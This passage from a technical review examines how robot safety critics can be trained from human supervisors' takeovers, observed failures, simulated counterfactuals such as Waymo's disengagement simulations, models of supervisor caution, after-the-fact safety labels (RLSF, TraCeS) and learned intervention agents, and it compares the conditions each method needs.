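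A designer can try to correct for slow reactions by moving the label earlier. *ValueFormer* (2026), which trains a failure detector partly on takeovers by remote operators, moves it 1.5 seconds earlier. It also does not train its yes-or-no warning on the preceding 3.5 seconds, because it is unclear whether the robot was already in trouble then. A fixed correction assumes a typical delay, but if operators' delays varied as much as those manufacturers' averages, 1.5 seconds would be about 0.7 seconds too much for some and 1.6 seconds too little for others. Even one person's timing varies, as Zhang and colleagues found, so a separate correction for each supervisor would not remove the problem.

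Supervisors seem to share some habits. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that all eight of their participants tended to take over after progress had slowed, and they fitted a single rule to the whole group. They used this rule as an artificial supervisor to compare six learning methods, and the resulting ranking matched the one from tests with real people. Artificial supervisors that took over at random or after poor actions gave different rankings. A critic might therefore learn something from one group that is useful for another, though all eight participants had experience controlling robots remotely and received the same instructions about when to intervene.

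None of these studies trained a takeover critic on one person and tested it on another. HIRL's results with other agents do not show whether a critic works for a new supervisor, because the only two supervisors were Saunders and a co-author, who had helped define the catastrophes. Recordings like those used by Jiang and colleagues could make it possible to test this with little effort. Several people could mark when they would take over in the same set of runs, and the designer could train a critic on one person's marks and compare its alarms with the other people's marks. Letting the robot continue after each mark in a simulator would also show which takeovers were necessary.

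## Training one critic on failures and takeovers together

The log of a supervised robot usually contains many takeovers, where the supervisor saw danger, and a few failures that she missed. A critic trained on both could avoid some of the errors of a critic trained on only one. The designer has to decide how strongly a takeover counts as evidence that the robot would have failed.

### Counting a takeover as a failure

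The simplest rule sets the label e to 1 when either a failure or a takeover occurs. LaND's disengagement label already works this way, since the person disengaged the robot both before and after collisions.

At the ledge, the supervisor takes over 90 per cent of the time when the robot reaches the last position. Without a discount, the merged label gives these values:

| Steps from the ledge | Risk with nobody watching | Merged estimate |
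|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.2375 |

The merged estimate is 1.9 times the true risk in every row. If the robot behaves before a takeover as it would with nobody watching, the correct merged value is never below the true risk, because every run that would have ended in a failure now ends in a failure or a takeover. This also holds with a discount, since a takeover comes no later than the failure it prevents.

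The rule causes false alarms because it counts every takeover as a prevented failure. In the earlier example with the loose wheel and the nervous supervisor, the merged label is correctly 1 for both kinds of danger, but it is also 0.5 for the harmless corridor.

A designer could instead count each takeover as a fraction of a failure. At the ledge, a weight of 0.5 gives the right risk, because half the takeovers there prevented a fall. But the right weight is 0 in the corridor and 1 for the dangers the supervisor can see. Using 0.5 everywhere halves the critic's value in the corridor, but also halves it for real dangers.

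### Two outputs with separate thresholds

A critic can also keep the failure and takeover labels separate. A single network produces an estimate for each, and each estimate has its own recursion.

Suppose the loose wheel topples the robot only 30 per cent of the time. The merged label gives the wheel 0.3 and the corridor 0.5, so any threshold that stops the robot for the wheel also stops it in the corridor. With two outputs, the designer can set separate thresholds, such as 0.2 for failures and 0.6 for takeovers. The gate then stops the robot for the wheel and for visible dangers but lets it through the corridor. SEVI's gate also has two thresholds, though its second output measures uncertainty.

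If the program records a safe ending when a takeover cuts a run short, the failure output will be too low, because the takeover hides any failure that would have followed (censoring). The program can instead treat the rest of the run as unobserved and compute the target from the critic's own estimate for the action the agent would have taken next.

At the ledge, the supervisor misses one in ten of the robot's arrivals at the last position. With a discount of 0.8, those misses are enough for the critic to learn that the average value there is 0.4. "Forward" from two steps away then gets a value of 0.32, which is correct for an unsupervised robot. If the program counted takeovers as safe endings, that value would be 0.032.

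Training one critic on both failures and takeovers works only if the supervisor sometimes lets the robot continue, and if the times she fails to take over are random given the critic's inputs. If she takes over every time, the critic has no examples of what happens when the robot continues, so its estimate for the last position before the takeover is a guess.

### Simulating the moments after a takeover

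With a good simulator, a designer can estimate what the robot would have done if nobody had taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the self-driving car company Waymo does this after its test drivers disengage the software.

The simulator starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement. It then runs the driving software on the recorded sensor data for a few seconds to find where the car would have gone. Waymo uses the software version that was in the car at the time, because later versions were improved using lessons from the same disengagements.

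Next, the program checks whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user. An overlap does not always mean a collision. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian on the sidewalk, but the test driver took over and kept going. The driver behind had no reason to brake, so that car's recorded path runs into the slowed simulated car. In such cases, the program replaces the recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve. If the vehicles still touch, Waymo counts a simulated contact.

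The data cover 6.1 million miles with test drivers in 2019 and 65,000 miles without them in 2019 and 2020, all around Phoenix, Arizona.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, such as at a junction | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car. A test driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind but can often prevent a collision at a junction, so a failure critic trained only on the actual contacts would learn mostly about rear-end contacts. Five of the eight most serious contacts, those with actual or expected airbag deployment, were simulated.

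One of the 18 actual contacts happened without a test driver. The other 17 and the 29 simulated contacts bring the total for supervised driving to 46, or 2.7 times the number that occurred.

Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact after more than 99.9 per cent of disengagements. They recorded 29 simulated contacts, which implies at least 29,000 disengagements, so counting every disengagement as a failure would overstate the number of contacts by a factor of more than 600. However, only a tiny fraction of the disengagements were related to safety, and a designer would remove the routine ones before merging the labels.

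### How simulator errors affect the estimate

The simulator supplies the missing term in the identity linking failures and takeovers, so its mistakes go straight into the risk estimate:

estimated risk = observed failures + takeovers × [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of takeovers that prevented a failure. The simulator correctly finds a failure in a share h of those takeovers and wrongly finds one in a share f of the rest. A perfect simulator has h = 1 and f = 0. At the last position before the ledge, h = 0.8 and f = 0.1 would give 0.05 + 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.05) = 0.455, fairly close to the true value of 0.5.

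When few takeovers are necessary, false contacts matter much more than missed ones. Suppose 30 out of 30,000 takeovers prevented a collision. A simulator that misses a tenth of those collisions undercounts by 3. One that wrongly finds a collision in 0.1 per cent of the other takeovers adds about 30, roughly doubling the count.

Waymo's models of other road users always give the same response to the same situation, although real reaction times vary. If four in five real drivers would brake in time and the model does too, the simulator records no contact, even though the true chance of contact is 20 per cent. Schwall and colleagues chose these models for simplicity and call the simulations "informative, but not definitive".

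*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that any simulation requires validation and that Waymo uses road driving for this. A designer can start the simulator at recorded moments when nobody took over and compare its predictions with what followed. The same check isn't possible for takeovers, because the recording doesn't show what would have happened without them.

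Waymo uses the simulations to count contacts and to test changes to its software. A designer could also use the simulated outcomes as failure labels for a critic, but the critic would then learn the simulator's errors. For example, a simulator that doesn't model loose wheels will predict that a robot with one would have driven on safely.

### Finding the cause of a takeover

*DRARL* (disengagement-reason-augmented reinforcement learning; Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for what led to a disengagement. It starts from the idea that a driving policy tends to fail when another road user does something that was rare in its training.

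A prediction model learns from the policy's training history how other road users usually move. For each road user near the car, it generates 1,000 possible positions one second later. If the model gives the actual position a probability below 0.01 per cent, the program marks the movement as unfamiliar.

The program then searches the seconds before the disengagement for the first unfamiliar movement by each road user. If it finds none, it treats the disengagement as casual and discards it. Otherwise it rebuilds the event as a training scene. In some episodes, a cyclist rushes across the road as recorded and only then begins to react to the car. In others, the cyclist reacts to the car from the moment the recorded rush began, so the rush probably doesn't happen. This variety keeps the policy from overfitting to a single recording.

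Zhou and colleagues had records of 2,843 robotaxi disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou. They rebuilt 100 cases of a cyclist or pedestrian rushing across the road and 100 of a car cutting in, then trained on fewer than 5 per cent of them. The table compares DRARL with replaying the recordings and with rebuilding scenes around a random starting point.

| Training method | Rushing across: collisions / passed | Cutting in: collisions / passed |
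|---|---|---|
| Replay | 45% / 55% | 42% / 58% |
| Random starting point | 12% / 49% | 35% / 50% |
| DRARL | 0% / 82% | 6% / 81% |

With a random starting point, the car became too cautious and got stuck in 39 per cent of the first group of tests and 15 per cent of the second. Judging by DRARL's figures, its car still got stuck in 18 per cent of the first group and 13 per cent of the second. Building the scene from the moment of disengagement gave almost no improvement, because the policy had already made its mistake by then.

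The researchers tested the method on 2,400 frames of normal driving, treating each as if a driver had casually taken over there. The method correctly found no cause for the takeover in 92.5 per cent of them. In another 600 frames, the car's perception system had missed rubbish on the road, and the method correctly found no fault with the driving policy in 94.7 per cent.

Neither figure measures how often DRARL discards a real failure of the policy, which could happen if the policy mishandled a familiar situation. The rubbish test also shows why a safety critic would need a different filter. Discarding perception errors makes sense for Zhou and colleagues because they want to improve the driving policy, but for a safety critic, hitting an obstacle is a failure whichever part of the car caused it.

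### Modelling the supervisor

A designer without a simulator can try to work out what a supervisor's decisions reveal about danger. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a supervisor stops the agent with this probability:

P(stop) = 1 − e^(−α × D)

D is the total discounted danger the supervisor expects if the agent continues with its policy. The constant α and the discount used to calculate D describe the supervisor, and she stops the agent earlier when either is larger.

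Suppose a fall counts as a danger of 1 and the supervisor's discount is 0.8. For the half-and-half robot, D is 0.4 at the last position before the ledge and 0.16 one step back. A supervisor with α = 1 stops the robot 33 per cent of the time at the last position and 15 per cent one step back. With α = 5, these figures rise to 86 and 55 per cent.

The program uses Bayesian inference to estimate danger from the stops. It describes each state and action with a set of numbers taken from the agent's neural network and gives each number an unknown danger weight. Starting from a prior belief about these weights, it draws many possible sets and favours those that best explain both the stops and the runs without a stop. The agent then subtracts the estimated danger from its reward, learns a new policy and returns to the supervisor for more feedback.

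In the simulation, a simple robot had to reach a goal among five hazards. After 100 rounds with ten pieces of feedback each, it earned about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback. But the artificial supervisor followed exactly the formula that the program assumed, with the same kind of discounting, so the test was close to an ideal case.

Poletti and colleagues also showed 100 volunteers nine videos of a robot and asked whether and when they would stop it. For three of the four videos in their published comparison, the median human stopping time was close to the model's prediction for at least one of four discounts. This is modest support, because each median could match any of several predictions and the volunteers were not controlling a robot.

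The supervisor's stops alone also can't determine α and D separately, because the formula contains only their product. A supervisor with α = 5 who sees a danger of 0.4 behaves exactly like one with α = 1 who sees a danger of 2. Poletti and colleagues fixed α at 1, but a designer could use observed failures to set the scale. If the unsupervised robot falls in half its runs from the last position, D there must be 0.4, and the designer can then work out α from the supervisor's stops.

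Separating danger from caution should also make it easier to change supervisors, because the designer would only have to estimate the new person's α and discount. It does not solve the loose-wheel problem, though, because the model treats the absence of a stop as evidence of safety even if the supervisor could not see the danger.

### Labels added after the run

A person can also judge recorded runs, without having to react in time. As when ranking severity, the person only has to recognise danger, not define it.

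*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes a version called RLSF, short for reinforcement learning from safety feedback. An evaluator watches a run, the program divides it into segments, and the evaluator marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. Every step in a segment gets the same label. To save time, the program shows only runs that contain enough unfamiliar states.

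The classifier learns how often each step appears in safe and unsafe segments:

chance that a step is safe = safe appearances / (safe appearances + unsafe appearances)

A step counts as unsafe if its value is below one half. Suppose a robot passes through a doorway in 100 segments and later knocks something over in 60 of them. The doorway then gets a value of 0.4, so the program wrongly treats it as unsafe. Shorter segments reduce this error but require more labels.

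If the evaluator makes no mistakes and the data cover every state, the program can mistake safe steps for unsafe ones but not the reverse, because an unsafe step never appears in a segment marked safe. Chirra and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a policy that stays within the limit on estimated harm also stays within the limit on true harm.

The estimates from a simple simulated robot were also reused to train a robot dog from scratch. The dog had about as few violations as one trained with the true measure of harm, but earned somewhat less reward. This worked because the classifier used information about the surroundings and ignored each robot's own movements.

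RLSF requires the designer to specify how much total harm is acceptable. *TraCeS* (Low and Kumar, 2025) instead learns both the harm and the limit, using only one safe-or-unsafe label for each recorded run. Its model estimates the chance that the run is still safe after each step and divides it by the chance one step earlier. If these chances are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.19, the scores for the three steps are 0.95, 1 and 0.2, so most of the blame falls on the last step.

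TraCeS met the hidden safety limit on average in all 12 simulated tasks. In the eight tasks in the main comparison, it needed between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled runs, fewer than RLSF in six of them. It also began with a model trained on existing labelled data. If a person took 30 seconds to judge each run, labelling the new runs would take about 23 to 49 hours.

In both studies, however, a script that knew the true rules supplied the labels. A person would make mistakes, and a mistaken "safe" label would undermine RLSF's guarantee. TraCeS tends to assign most of the blame at or just after the step where a run exceeds the limit, so a safety critic would still need the recursion to predict the failure from earlier steps.

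Labelling a recorded run afterwards avoids censoring only if nobody interrupted the run. If the recording ends with a takeover, the evaluator has to guess what would have happened next, just as the supervisor did. To record unsafe behaviour without interruption, the designer must stage it, allow it to happen or produce it in a simulator.

### When a learned agent makes the routine corrections

Newer systems reduce the supervisor's work by training a second agent to step in when the robot needs help. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on robots that have stopped making progress but are not in danger.

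UniIntervene estimates how close the robot is to finishing, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares recent progress with an expected rate. It multiplies the shortfall by the distance still to go to get a score. Suppose older steps count as much as recent ones, and the estimate should rise by 0.02 per step but stays at 0.3 for five steps. The shortfall is 0.1 and the score is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The same stall at 0.9 scores 0.01. When the score is high enough, the agent searches its memory for a similar situation, finds a better state that the robot reached afterwards and steers towards it.

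In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) let the second agent keep learning while the robot learns. The agent chooses between leaving the robot alone, guiding it back to a demonstrated path and running a programmed sequence of movements. It also regularly withholds automated help temporarily to check how well the robot can manage without it. A person can override the system at any time.

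Both studies used five tasks on a real robot arm, though not exactly the same five. HIL-SERL relies on a person for all corrections, while AutoSERL derives corrections automatically from one demonstration.

| Study | Method | Final success rate | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
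| Lin and colleagues | HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Lin and colleagues | AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| Lin and colleagues | UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The share of steps a person controls depends on more than the method. When the robot learned to wipe a whiteboard with HIL-SERL, a person controlled 30.5 per cent of the steps in the first study and 63.1 per cent in the second. With UniIntervene++, a person or the second agent still controlled 56 per cent of the steps during training, but the robot needed less help over time. In a task where it moved a ring, its own policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent.

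In these systems, the second agent handles most of the stalls, so the remaining human takeovers are more likely to concern real danger and should make better safety labels. But there are very few of them. When the robot learned to fold a towel with UniIntervene++, the human share was 0.00 per cent, so a takeover critic would have practically nothing to learn from.

Lin and colleagues report that the remaining takeovers came mainly early in training, when the robot was still clumsy. A critic trained on them would learn the dangers of a policy the robot no longer uses. The automatic corrections also hide failures, as a supervisor's do. A designer should therefore record these corrections separately from human takeovers and use the periods without automated help to see what the robot does by itself.

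### Matching the method to the conditions

The choice among these methods depends on whether the designer can stage failures, whether the supervisor can react in time, and whether a reliable simulator exists. If none of these conditions holds, none of the methods has a sound source of labels.

| Method | Can the designer stage failures? | Can a supervisor react in time? | Can the designer trust a simulator? |
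|---|---|---|---|
| Count takeovers as failures | Not necessary | Yes, and she rarely takes over without need | Not necessary |
| Two outputs | Helpful, especially for dangers she always prevents | Yes, for the dangers she can see | Not necessary |
| Simulate what follows a takeover | Not necessary | Yes | Yes, for the next few seconds |
| DRARL | Not necessary | Yes | Yes, for the rebuilt scenes |
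| Model the supervisor | Helpful for setting the scale of danger | Yes, and her caution is fairly consistent | Not necessary |
| Label recorded runs (RLSF, TraCeS) | Yes, unless a simulator or old recordings can supply them | Not necessary | Only if the unsafe runs come from a simulator |
| Learned corrections with human override | Helpful, because few human takeovers remain | Yes, for the rare dangers left to her | Not necessary |
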